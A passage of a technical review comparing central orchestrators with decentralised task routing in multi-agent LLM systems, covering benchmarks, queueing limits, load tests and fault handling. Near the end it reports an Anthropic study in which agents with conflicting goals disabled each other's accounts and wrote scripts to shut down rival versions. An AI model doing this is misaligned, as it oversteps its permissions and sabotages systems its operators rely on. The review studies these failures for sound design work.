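Raising d from 0 to 0.0001 sends only one part in 5,000 to AgentNet, yet it increases the score from 0.217 to 0.750. This change also adds a coordinator that combines the answers, and gives each part its own round of planning and review. Sending the whole task through the coordinator as a single part would help separate these effects.

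Splitting tasks into parts didn't always help. It lowered AgentNet's BBH score from 0.953 to below 0.89. On AIME, the nearly all-central setup scored 0.600 with small parts and 0.659 with larger ones, compared with 0.619 when the task wasn't split.

AgentNet and the centrally controlled system differ in more than who assigns the work. AgentNet's agents could retrieve examples from their practice on 634 other BBH questions, which gave them an advantage on BBH. The central controller chose workers using the agents' skill ratings and success records. The two systems also set the randomness of the model's output differently.

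A BBH score of 0.217 is surprisingly low. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4o-mini scored 76% on a different set of BBH questions before any practice. A fault in this particular controller could explain the result, but Peng and colleagues can't check this because the records they analysed don't include the agents' answers. The gap between 0.217 and 0.953 is therefore weak evidence that decentralised coordination is better for such puzzles.

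Practice on MMLU-Pro didn't reliably help AgentNet on that benchmark. The two runs at d = 1 after this practice scored 0.464 and 0.822, too far apart to support a conclusion.

### Smaller parts gave steadier results

In all six cases, scores varied more between runs when the coordinator split the task into larger parts, with 1.1 to 4 times the variance found with small parts. Peng and colleagues attribute this to agents having more choices to make within larger parts, so small early differences can lead to different answers.

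Each estimate is rough because it comes from only two or three runs per setting, but the pattern is more credible because it held in all six cases. Steadier results weren't always better, since the highest scores on AIME and RBench-T came from larger parts. A builder might accept a slightly lower average when a task has to work the same way every day.

### Separating the team from the algorithm

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, developed a system that lets a builder separately change who is on the team, how its members coordinate, and which algorithm, such as voting or debate, combines their work.

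One experiment tested three teams with two algorithms on ten school mathematics problems. Changing the team while keeping the algorithm changed the score by up to two problems. This difference could be mostly chance, because the scores in a single run also differed by as much as 1.7 problems on average among three versions of one team that differed only in a label the algorithms never used.

The label named the agent accountable for the result, and it mattered when the algorithm let that agent write the final answer. On HotpotQA, moving the label from an agent running GLM-5.2 to one running DeepSeek raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.42, with a gain in all three repeats. The score rose because a different model wrote the answer, rather than because the agents were organised differently.

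None of the algorithms clearly beat the best single model. The best algorithm tied with that model on four of the five benchmarks and scored 0.54 against 0.53 on HotpotQA. The single model already had perfect scores on several benchmarks, so a team could not do better on those.

Chen and colleagues also trained a router to choose an algorithm for each task. In a simulation, the router chose the best algorithm for 82% of the last 50 tasks. The researchers had set in advance how well each algorithm would do on each type of task, so the simulation tests whether the router can learn a known pattern. In a trial of 18 tasks with real models, the router mostly settled on one low-cost algorithm.

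If the firm wants to compare its orchestrator with a shared task board, it should use the same models in both designs and have the same model write the final answer. It should also run each task several times, because a difference of one or two tasks in ten could be chance.

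## Handling many tasks at once

Most of the experiments so far gave each team one task at a time. The firm's tasks arrive whether or not its agents are free, so the firm also needs to know how many tasks a design can handle without an ever-growing backlog. A central orchestrator can run out of time to make decisions or room in its context window, and each problem has its own remedy.

### How fast an orchestrator can decide

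Suppose each task needs r decisions from the orchestrator, such as how to split it or whether to accept a result, and each decision takes s seconds. An orchestrator that makes one decision at a time can handle at most 1/(rs) tasks per second. If each task needs four decisions of five seconds each, it takes 20 seconds of the orchestrator's time, so the limit is three tasks a minute.

Delays grow well before that limit because tasks arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing formula assumes that arrivals and decision times both vary at random. It gives the average time a task spends waiting for decisions and having them made:

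time = service time / (1 − utilisation)

The service time here is 20 seconds, and utilisation is the share of the time that the orchestrator is busy.

| Tasks per minute | Utilisation | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 2.4 | 80% | 100 seconds |
| 2.85 | 95% | 400 seconds |

Going from 2.4 to 2.85 tasks a minute adds 19% more work but makes the average time four times as long.

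Whether this matters depends on how long the workers take. If a program takes a coding agent 40 minutes, an orchestrator handling three programs a minute could keep 120 coding agents busy. The firm has one, so its coding agent would be overloaded long before its orchestrator. If each task took a worker only one minute, three workers could keep up with the orchestrator, and a fourth would not increase the number of tasks completed.

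*RouteBalance* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2026) measured this bottleneck in a central router that assigns requests to language models. One version decided on one request at a time. Requests began to queue when they arrived at 24 per second, and at 42 per second they waited up to 59 seconds. Another version decided on requests in small groups, so that each group shared the slow steps, and its average wait stayed below 0.2 seconds.

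### How much an orchestrator can read

If four workers each return a 2,000-token report, every round adds 8,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context. A 200,000-token window would fill after 25 rounds, even with nothing else in it. If the orchestrator managed twelve such tasks in one window, each round would add 96,000 tokens and only two rounds would fit.

The orchestrator also rereads earlier reports each time it makes a decision. If 8,000 new tokens arrive in each of ten rounds, it receives 80,000 tokens in total but processes 8,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 440,000. Storing the processed text between calls can reduce the computation needed for rereading.

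*OrchBench* (2026) uses a simulation to test how well a central planner passes information between the parts of a job. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and up to 100 agents, the plans passed on 98.1% of the information that later parts needed when a job had 500 parts, but only 44.1% when it had 1,000. The firm's four-part task is far smaller, but a single orchestrator could lose track of what each worker needs in a very large project.

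Shortening the reports that agents pass to each other saves less time than the reduction in length suggests. *MAServeBench* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow in which two analyst agents report to a third, which combines their findings, and a fourth verifies the result. Passing on only the analysts' answers, instead of their full reports, cut total input by 29% but total time by only 5%.

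Cutting the wrong material can create more work. In one run of a research system, the writer received unreviewed drafts instead of reviewed ones. The writer's first input was 7.5% shorter, but the system then needed another round of revision and read 28.4% more in total.

### One orchestrator per task

The standard remedy for both limits is to start a separate orchestrator for each task. Ten orchestrators like the one above could handle 30 tasks a minute, and each context window would hold only one task. Only shared state, such as each agent's backlog, its record of success and any common files, has to stay central. An ordinary database can hold this state and respond far faster than a language model can decide.

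Separate orchestrators can still overload the same agent. If twelve of them check the backlogs at the same moment and find the general agent idle, all twelve may send it a task. The database can prevent this by choosing the agent and updating its backlog in one operation, like the lock on a shared task board.

The orchestrators may also share the same models. *INFRAMIND* (Kabir, Zheng and Lou, 2026) studied MasRouter, which plans each task separately but runs every plan on the same five models. At 200 tasks a minute, the small models had an average of 133 requests running or waiting, while the larger ones had eight. MasRouter kept choosing the same models because it does not consider load. When tasks arrived 20 times as fast, each model's share of the requests changed by at most 1.11 percentage points.

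In that system, the queues formed at the models rather than at the planner. According to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the slowest component can change with the type of request, the model, the tools, the orchestration and the hardware. A builder should therefore find out where tasks are waiting before replacing a central orchestrator.

### Central routers that take account of load

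A central router can avoid MasRouter's mistake by checking how busy the models are. Da and Kalyvianaki's RouteBalance does this for 13 copies of four models, which range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. It collects requests for a fraction of a second and then takes four steps:

1. It finds the 50 most similar requests in a set of past examples, and uses them to predict the quality and length of each model's answer.
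2. It checks how busy every copy is.
3. Starting with the request that it expects to take longest, it scores every copy by a weighted sum of quality, speed and cost.
4. It sends the request to the copy with the highest score, and adds that request to the copy's load before scoring the next one.

The router divides differences in quality by the range of predicted quality within the group. Under heavy load the groups are larger and the range is usually wider, so a small advantage in quality counts for less relative to speed. As load rose from 12 to 42 requests per second, the share of requests sent to the largest model fell from 39% to 32%.

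When set to favour quality, AvengersPro, a router that ignores load, sent 55% of requests to the largest model at every arrival rate. Its average response time rose from 5.9 to 14.3 seconds as requests arrived faster, while RouteBalance's stayed below 4.9 seconds with answers at least as good. Da and Kalyvianaki tested 246 combinations of competing routers, settings and arrival rates. In 231 of them, at least one setting of RouteBalance was as good as or better than the competing router on quality, speed and cost, and better on at least one of the three. At equal quality, RouteBalance's median reduction in response time grew from 23% at the lightest load to 60% at the heaviest.

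RouteBalance handles single model calls, but an agent's task usually needs several. *Chimera* (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a central scheduler for workflows of up to four stages. The scheduler predicts each model's chance of success and estimates the delay from the amount of text the model still has to generate. It picks the model most likely to succeed among those nearly as fast as the fastest.

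Suppose a small model could finish in 10 seconds and a large one in 14, and the builder accepts times up to 50% longer than the fastest. Chimera can use the large model, because 14 seconds is under the 15-second limit. If more work arrives and the large model's time rises to 20 seconds, Chimera uses the small one. It keeps later stages of the same workflow on the model it chose first.

Chimera also puts the workflows with the least predicted work left at the front of the queue. In Ni and colleagues' tests, ordering by the work left in the whole workflow cut queueing time by 15–34% compared with ordering by the next call alone. To stop long workflows from waiting forever, Chimera moves them forward after they have been passed over too many times.

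On programming and mathematics tasks, Chimera was on average 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as the competing systems and scored 8.0 to 9.5 percentage points higher. Those systems didn't choose models by expected quality, so the higher scores mainly reflect the value of matching tasks to models. Scheduling took at most 0.65 seconds per workflow, or 2.2% of the total time. A central router therefore needn't be slow if it uses small trained predictors instead of calling a large language model for every choice.

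### How DEALS makes a routing decision

DEALS accounts for load without a central router. Each agent keeps a separate queue for each type of task and decides whether to work on a task or forward it, using two numbers for each agent.

The first is the agent's backlog of that type of task, B. The second is its success rate, q, which Huang and colleagues smooth so that one or two early results don't count for too much:

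q = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

An agent with eight successes in ten attempts gets 9/12 = 0.75. A new agent starts at 0.5, and a single success raises it to 0.67 instead of 1.

Agent i then calculates a score for forwarding the task to each neighbour j:

R = B_i − B_j + V(q_j − q_i)

The weight V sets how much skill counts relative to backlog. Agent i forwards the task to the highest-scoring neighbour if that score is above a margin, which was 1 in the experiments. Otherwise, it does the task itself.

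Suppose a coding task arrives at the firm's coding agent, whose neighbours are the general agent and the mathematics agent. These are their figures for coding tasks:

| Agent | Backlog | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 12 | 0.8 |
| General agent | 2 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics agent | 0 | 0.1 |

The best choice depends on V:

| V | Score for the general agent | Score for the mathematics agent | Decision |
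|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | Forward to the mathematics agent |
| 20 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 − 14 = −2 | Forward to the general agent |
| 80 | 10 − 16 = −6 | 12 − 56 = −44 | Keep the task |

With V = 0, the task goes to an agent that will probably fail. With V = 80, the coding agent would forward it to the general agent only if the coding agent's backlog were at least 18 tasks longer than the general agent's. A useful way to choose V is to decide how many extra queued tasks a ten-point advantage in success rate is worth. It is worth two tasks when V = 20 and eight when V = 80.

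The rule is based on *backpressure routing*, a method from data networks that moves traffic from longer queues to shorter ones. *Multi-Agent Q-Learning Aided Backpressure Routing Algorithm for Delay Reduction* (2017) explains that the method achieves the maximum throughput, meaning the most traffic delivered per unit of time, by exploring every possible route, including loops. To limit loops, agents in DEALS can't return a task directly to its sender, and each task has a hop limit of three. Huang and colleagues don't prove that DEALS achieves the maximum throughput with these changes.

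An agent can also split a task by solving one part and putting the rest back in its own queue, and the router may then send it to another agent. The parts run one after another, so the firm's program and proof wouldn't run in parallel. The limit of three forwards still applies after a split.

A builder who copies this design should consider three changes:

- **Measure backlog in time.** DEALS counts a 40-minute program and a two-minute repair as one task each. Chimera and RouteBalance estimate the amount of work instead.
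- **Include other types of task.** A general agent with nine coding tasks in progress reports a backlog of zero for mathematics, even though all its tasks share the same capacity.
- **Limit waiting times.** An agent always takes its next task from its longest queue. A single proof could wait indefinitely while coding tasks keep arriving.

### What the DEALS experiments show

Huang and colleagues tested DEALS on mathematics problems, the BBH reasoning puzzles and the MMLU-Pro exam questions. The agents first practised on other questions, which set their success rates, and these stayed fixed during the test. One team had three agents running different models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families:

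| V | Mathematics | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.29% | 56% | 43% |
| 20 | 60.71% | 66% | 47% |
| 80 | 73.57% | 73% | 53% |

Success rates matter when the agents differ in skill. With V = 0, the three agents each finished about a third of the mathematics problems. With V = 80, the Qwen agent finished 138 of the 140, so a fixed rule that sent all mathematics to Qwen would have made nearly the same choices.

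Mixing models added little accuracy. The mixed team averaged 66.52% over the three benchmarks with V = 80, while a team of three Qwen agents averaged 66.14%. Adding agents didn't always help. On mathematics, a team of five with three Qwen agents scored 72.86%, but adding two more Llama agents lowered the score to 67.86%.

DEALS also finished 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet, another system whose agents route tasks among themselves. AgentNet worked on only one task at a time, while a team of three DEALS agents could have 27 in progress, nine per agent. Running tasks concurrently could therefore explain the whole difference.

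The experiments don't include a central router that accounts for load, although Huang and colleagues discuss RouteBalance and Chimera. Such a router could have made the same decisions as DEALS, because every agent in these tests was connected to every other and could see all the backlogs and success rates. The calculation is also simple enough for one program to do for the whole team.

The throughput result is therefore good evidence that handling tasks concurrently helps, but very weak evidence that decentralised routing does. A fair test would give a central router the same agents, the same 27 places for tasks and the same success rates, then raise the arrival rate until one design fell behind. In the published algorithm for DEALS, all the tasks are already in the queues at the start, so the results don't show how many arrivals per minute the system can sustain.

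### Accounting for memory and later work

Backlog and success rates don't measure what an agent has already read. If the research agent has just studied several routing methods, it can probably answer another question about them with less work. Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Augmented Backpressure for Decentralized Management of Agentic Networks*, account for this stored material when routing tasks. Their rule gives an action a higher score for shortening a long queue, but subtracts the expected effect on later queues and a penalty for cost.

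Suppose the firm's coding agent can finish two programs an hour and its testing agent can check one. If every program needs a check, the firm can accept only one program an hour without a growing backlog. If stored test results make half the checks unnecessary, the testing agent has less work per program, and the firm can accept up to two an hour.

In a simulation, the new rule kept the backlog under control up to a load of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for plain backpressure and 0.5 for always choosing the shortest queue. Zhang and colleagues then tried a simpler version on four real graphics processors. It completed 2.82 requests per second on time and plain backpressure completed 2.41, but the margins of error overlap.

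In the test on real hardware, one external program routed all the requests. The result is therefore modest evidence for considering memory when routing, which a central router can also do.

### How success rates fall under load

Under heavy load, a system can keep producing correct answers but deliver them too late. Kabir and colleagues measured both accuracy and timeliness on 500 mathematics problems. They compared MasRouter, MoA, which combines answers from several models, and their own system, InfraMind. InfraMind checks the load and the time remaining before each agent's turn, then chooses a model and how thoroughly it should reason. Each cell gives the share of all problems answered correctly, then the share answered correctly within 300 seconds:

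| Tasks per minute | MoA | MasRouter | InfraMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.4% / 74.4% | 67.4% / 67.4% | 82.0% / 82.0% |
| 50 | 73.8% / 2.2% | 72.8% / 37.0% | 75.6% / 42.6% |
| 100 | 74.8% / 0.4% | 70.6% / 33.4% | 75.2% / 45.0% |

MoA would be useless to a customer who needed an answer within five minutes, yet it would score about equally well at all three loads on a benchmark that ignored time.

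InfraMind also put urgent requests first in these tests, while the other systems did not. When all the systems put urgent requests first, with deadlines from 10 to 300 seconds and at 50 tasks a minute, InfraMind answered 33.8% of the problems correctly and on time, compared with 20.4% for MasRouter. Considering load therefore seems to help even when the queues work the same way.

Unnecessary waiting can have a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues compared two versions of a workflow that differed only in whether the four independent analyses at the start ran in parallel or one after another. At the second-lowest of four arrival rates, 100% of the parallel workflows met a deadline of about six minutes, compared with 4% of the sequential ones.

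Time limits can also reduce accuracy by cutting off checks. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, had four designs extract 25 kinds of information from company filings:

- **Sequential.** Agents work one after another in a fixed order.
- **Parallel.** Several agents work at once, and another merges their results.
- **Orchestrator.** A supervisor assigns the work and can send doubtful results back twice.
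- **Self-correcting.** A checker can demand up to three rounds of correction.

They then raised the number of documents per day while keeping computing resources fixed. The scores below come from tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Wrong and missing values both lower the score, and a perfect score is 1.

| Design | 1,000 a day | 25,000 a day | 50,000 a day | 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
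| Sequential | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| Orchestrator | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.891 |
| Self-correcting | 0.943 | 0.924 | 0.898 | 0.871 |

The self-correcting design went from best to worst. Kulkarni and Kulkarni attribute this to its correction rounds, which created queues until time limits cut the rounds short. The orchestrator also lost its lead, though less sharply. A builder could plan for this by running fewer optional checks as the backlog grows, instead of losing whichever checks the time limit cuts off.

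None of the four designs used decentralised routing, so the study doesn't show whether decentralised routing would have coped better. Kulkarni and Kulkarni don't give the time limits or the pattern of arrivals, and some of their headline figures conflict with their tables. For example, they say an optimised orchestrator cost 1.15 times as much as the sequential design, but the tables show it costing 21% less. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact volumes at which the designs' ranking changes are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

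An orchestrator that manages many tasks may also make errors if it has to shorten or discard earlier reports to fit new ones into its context window. *OrchBench* found a large loss of information in very large jobs, but that is only indirect evidence about many small tasks sharing one window. Giving each task its own orchestrator avoids the problem.

Finally, it can make sense for a busy system to use weaker agents or less thorough reasoning so that more tasks finish on time. On MMLU-Pro at 100 tasks a minute, a version of InfraMind without load information answered 61.0% of questions correctly, but only 21.8% both correctly and on time. With load information, accuracy fell to 57.8%, but the share answered correctly and on time rose to 28.0%. For the firm, letting the general agent repair a login page is better than leaving customers locked out for an hour, but a proof that nobody needs until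 next week can wait for the mathematics agent.

### How to run a load test

A load test sends tasks at increasing rates until the system can no longer keep up. The firm could compare its orchestrator with decentralised routing as follows:

1. **Prepare the tasks.** Use a realistic mix of tasks whose results can be checked, and set a deadline for each type before comparing the designs. Qiu and colleagues set theirs at 1.5 times the time within which 95% of tasks finished at low load.
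2. **Match the designs.** Give both the same models, tools and number of tasks in progress, and the same information about backlogs and success rates.
3. **Start with a low rate.** This shows how long tasks take and how often they succeed when they hardly have to wait.
4. **Raise the rate in steps.** Send tasks at random intervals around each average rate, with the same tasks and arrival times for both designs. Don't wait for one task to finish before sending the next, because that would prevent a backlog from forming.
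5. **Reset between runs.** Empty the queues, clear any stored results and let the system warm up. Otherwise, the second design could benefit from work done for the first.
6. **Check whether the backlog keeps growing.** Zhang and colleagues ignore the first fifth of each run, then check both the average backlog and whether it is still rising. The highest rate at which it stays under control is the system's sustainable load.
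7. **Repeat with bursts.** Keep the average rate the same but let more tasks arrive close together.
8. **Repeat each test.** Change the arrival times and the order of the tasks. In Da and Kalyvianaki's repeated runs, the average response time of one competing setting varied by 41%.

Differences between systems can be larger when tasks arrive in bursts. With fairly steady arrivals, InfraMind finished 44.8% of tasks on time and MasRouter finished 39.6%. With bursts, InfraMind finished 34.6% on time and MasRouter finished 18.6%.

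The main result should be the share of all tasks sent that the system finishes correctly and on time. Leaving out failed or unfinished tasks would make an overloaded system look better than it is. Tokens per second can also be misleading. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of requests a server could process at once, the server produced 14.6% more tokens per second but finished 22.5% fewer tasks on time.

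The firm should also record how long tasks wait for the orchestrator, for each agent and for the models. It can test whether the orchestrator is the bottleneck by adding a second one and changing nothing else. If the sustainable load hardly rises, the bottleneck is elsewhere, and decentralising the routing probably won't raise the load much either.

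## Testing what happens when a part fails

An agent or orchestrator can crash, stall, return a wrong answer or undo another agent's work. Load tests don't cover these failures because they are designed on the assumption that every part of the system works.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 types of failure and sorted them by cause into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and missing or inadequate checks. These failures all occur while the system is still running, so crashes and lost messages need a separate category.

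Someone running a system sees the symptom before the cause, so it helps to sort failures by how they show:

| What happens | With an orchestrator | With decentralised routing | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent stops | A worker's crash delays one part, but the orchestrator's crash stops every task it manages | The tasks that agent holds are stuck, while others continue | Saved state, reassignment, a standby orchestrator |
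| An agent is slow | The orchestrator can move the work if it notices | Other agents can take unclaimed work, but not work the slow agent holds | Time limits, backup copies |
| Agents' work conflicts | Less likely if the plan gives each agent separate files | More likely, because agents choose work at the same time | Locks, checks before merging |
| An agent gives a wrong answer | The orchestrator may pass it to every worker | Other agents may build on it, and none has the job of checking | Redundancy, independent checks |

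### When an agent stops

Suppose the coding agent crashes 30 minutes into writing the route planner. An orchestrator with a time limit detects the missing result and gives the program to the general agent. On a shared task board, the coding agent's claim expires and the general agent takes over. Both designs lose the 30 minutes of work unless the coding agent saved its files and a short progress note after each step.

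A restart can repeat an action. If the coding agent emails a supplier and crashes before recording that it did, its replacement will send the email again. To prevent this, the firm can give each outside action a number and have the email program refuse any request whose number has already been used.

If the research agent forwards the proof and the mathematics agent then crashes, no other agent has the task. So the research agent should keep a copy until it receives the result, and send the task to another agent if the result is late.

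The orchestrator is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure stops the whole system. If it keeps a ledger outside its context window, the firm can restart it and continue from the last entry. A standby orchestrator recovers faster. It monitors a regular signal from the active one and takes over when the signal stops. But the first orchestrator may only be slow, and then the two will give conflicting instructions. To prevent this, each takeover gets a higher number, which the new orchestrator attaches to its instructions, and the workers and the ledger reject any instruction with a lower number. The firm's tasks take tens of minutes, so a restart is probably enough.

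Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested automatic replacement by killing agents at random. Their system wraps each agent in a component called a proxy. If the agent misses a time limit, or reviews keep finding fault with its work, the proxy asks a separate "meta-agent" to create a replacement. They compared this with a remedy from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, in which agents challenge each other's work and an inspector corrects every message. These are the shares of tasks completed correctly:

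| Test | Design | No faults | Agents killed | Agents killed, prompts and outputs garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building desktop programs | MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.7% |
| Building desktop programs | Challenges and inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Science questions | MA-Mesh | 67.7% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| Science questions | Challenges and inspector | 65.2% | 35.4% | 16.3% |

An inspector can correct a wrong message but can't supply a missing one. This is good evidence for time limits and replacement agents, which either design can use. Spare copies also helped the bidding teams in Minecraft when agents dropped out. However, Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent, which do the repairs, never fail, so their tests don't cover that case.

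### When an agent is slow

An observer who receives nothing from an agent can't tell whether it is slow or has crashed. If agents send a signal after each step, the observer can tell the difference. But an agent that keeps repeating a failing step can still send signals, so the system also needs a limit on total time.

Suppose 95% of the firm's programs are ready within 60 minutes. If a program isn't ready by then, the orchestrator can give a copy of the task to the general agent and accept whichever version passes the tests first. Only one program in 20 needs a backup, so this adds little extra work. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that MapReduce, an older system for processing data on many machines, handles slow machines this way. A shared board can do the same by letting a second agent claim late items. Backups are unsuitable for actions that must happen only once, such as placing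 an order.

A short delay may grow as it passes through a system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) measures this as *amplification*, the increase in total time divided by the delay the tester added. In a simple system with a planner and a coder, a one-second delay in the planner's first model call added an average of 1.05 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents write software together, the same delay added an average of 48 seconds and a median of 14.

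The paper attributes the ChatDev result to the delay spreading through later interactions. Ordinary variation may explain part of it, because language models can take a different route to an answer on each run, and a few long runs could raise the average. A builder should therefore also measure how much the total time varies without any added delay.

### A test of assigned and self-chosen work

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws graphics. Each job had 20 subtasks, each of which was one function in its own file. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

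Every job came in three versions, which differed in how many subtasks depended on the one before. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup from using a team. If 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents need 0.1 of one agent's time for the sequential part and 0.9/5 = 0.18 for the rest, or 0.28 in total. They can therefore be at most 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6 times as fast as one agent.

| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Share that can run in parallel | Greatest speed-up with five agents |
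|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 90% | 3.6 times |
| Mixed | 10 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Highly serial | 16 | 20% | 1.2 times |

In the first experiment, a program assigned all the subtasks before the work began and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents claimed subtasks themselves. The researchers call the first condition centralised, although it had no live orchestrator. In both conditions, a program kept the task list and the file locks, so the second also had central parts.

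Teams with assigned work gained most on the highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. On the highly parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell short of the limit, while Claude teams stayed close to it. Letting agents choose their own work changed the results considerably:

| Median result | Assigned beforehand | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
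| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own work were typically slower than a single agent. They lost time when agents overwrote files or started subtasks too early. In one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the first subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

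All the agents replied at once from the same task list and couldn't see each other's choices until the next round, which probably made such clashes more common. A board that confirms each claim before the agent starts work, as DeLM's does, would prevent many of them.

Self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more *idle rounds*, in which an agent communicated but finished nothing. In a Claude run, one agent reported 13 times in a row that it was still blocked on the same subtask. In a Gemini run, 45% of replies did no useful work. An idle agent repeatedly offered to take over a teammate's subtasks and congratulated the teammate on finishing them.

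Idle agents still use tokens. On the highly serial jobs, even teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent, while working 1.13 times as fast.

Letting agents choose their own work reduced the wait for stragglers by only about 1.2 seconds per round, and teams with assigned work still finished sooner. The researchers relied on natural differences in speed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one agent is stuck for 20 minutes.

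The medians probably overstate how well the self-organising teams performed. When a run reached the limit on rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice and excluded it only if it still failed. All 91 of these repeats were for teams whose agents chose their own work.

This is strong evidence for giving each agent a separate share of the subtasks when the builder has a complete list of them. It is weaker evidence for using a live orchestrator, which the researchers didn't test, or against using a task board with better control over how agents claim subtasks.

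### Checks before merging

Locks prevent two agents from editing the same file at once, but changes to different files can also conflict. Suppose the coding agent changes the route planner from miles to kilometres while the general agent adds a fuel calculation that expects miles. Each change passes its own tests, but together they give the wrong fuel cost. The firm can avoid this by letting agents work on separate copies and having a program merge one change at a time and fully test the combined version.

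Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based game. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 agents merged most of their changes, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

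In some swarms, the prompt made one agent the "CEO" and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were poor in every version. Naming a leader in the prompt is therefore unlikely to fix merging problems by itself.

Agents can also conflict because their goals are incompatible. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing versions. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

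One orchestrator would normally set a single target language, but two orchestrators in different departments could still set conflicting ones. A merge test can't show which goal is right. The firm should give one agent or person control of each shared system, withhold administrator rights from the rest, and tell agents to ask a person when instructions conflict.

### When other agents build on a wrong answer

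A crash is usually easier to notice than a wrong or incomplete answer. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged, delayed or removed messages between agents. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content and zero when the final handoff never arrived.

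At the firm, the research report could arrive without its line about the limit of 20 stops per van and still seem complete. A program can catch this by rejecting any report that lacks a method, a source or a list of assumptions. The program can't check whether the assumptions are correct, so the mathematics agent should still compare them with the original paper.

Huang and colleagues studied how well systems with different structures perform when one agent makes mistakes. They tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In each system they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages.

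| Structure | Systems | Average drop in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Two debaters and a judge; a team of four with a solver and a critic | 5.5 |
| Flat | Two agents in conversation; one model playing several roles | 10.5 |
| Linear | A five-role software team; an analyst, a coder and a tester | 23.7 |

The researchers recommend hierarchies, but their explanation relies on redundancy. The agent at the top saw several answers to the same problem, so it could reject a bad one. An orchestrator that gives each part to one worker has no other answers to compare. In the main tests, the faulty agent was also a debater or solver, never the judge or critic above it.

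Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking. Under communication faults, their flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for a sequential design and 3.2% for a hierarchical one. In the sequential and hierarchical designs, the worker's evidence reached the agent making the final decision by a single route. The flat design had two routes, and the fault affected only one of them.

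The second route raised success by about 67 percentage points when the final handoff was lost, but made almost no difference when an earlier message was lost. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the final handoff, so the 53.0% figure depends heavily on where the researchers placed the faults.

Both studies therefore support redundancy, which came from another agent's answer in the first study and another route to the same evidence in the second. Neither compares an orchestrator with agents that route tasks among themselves.

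Review can also repair mistakes. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the coder's instructions, the score of the analyst, coder and tester team fell from 76.2% to 43.3% on programming problems. Letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector raised it to 75.0%. But they also found that a comment saying the bug had been fixed could lead all six systems to accept faulty code, so the firm's testing agent should run the program instead of relying on the coding agent's description.

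More reviewers don't always help, because agents influence one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. Anthropic tested this tendency by giving groups of four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice and private facts that favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups of other models in 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. It is safer to have reviewers record their answers before they see anyone else's.

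### Why an orchestrator's weaknesses affect every worker

Reid and colleagues describe *cascading reliability failures*, in which one agent's errors spread through a group and other agents reinforce them. An orchestrator can easily start a cascade because it writes every worker's instructions.

Suppose the firm asks for a limit on the route planner's worst-case running time, but the orchestrator misreads this as the average. It tells the coding agent to reduce the average time, the mathematics agent to prove a limit on it and the testing agent to measure it. The results all agree and pass their checks, but none of them establishes a limit on the worst-case time. If the mathematics agent alone had misread the request, its proof wouldn't match the tests, and the orchestrator could notice the discrepancy.

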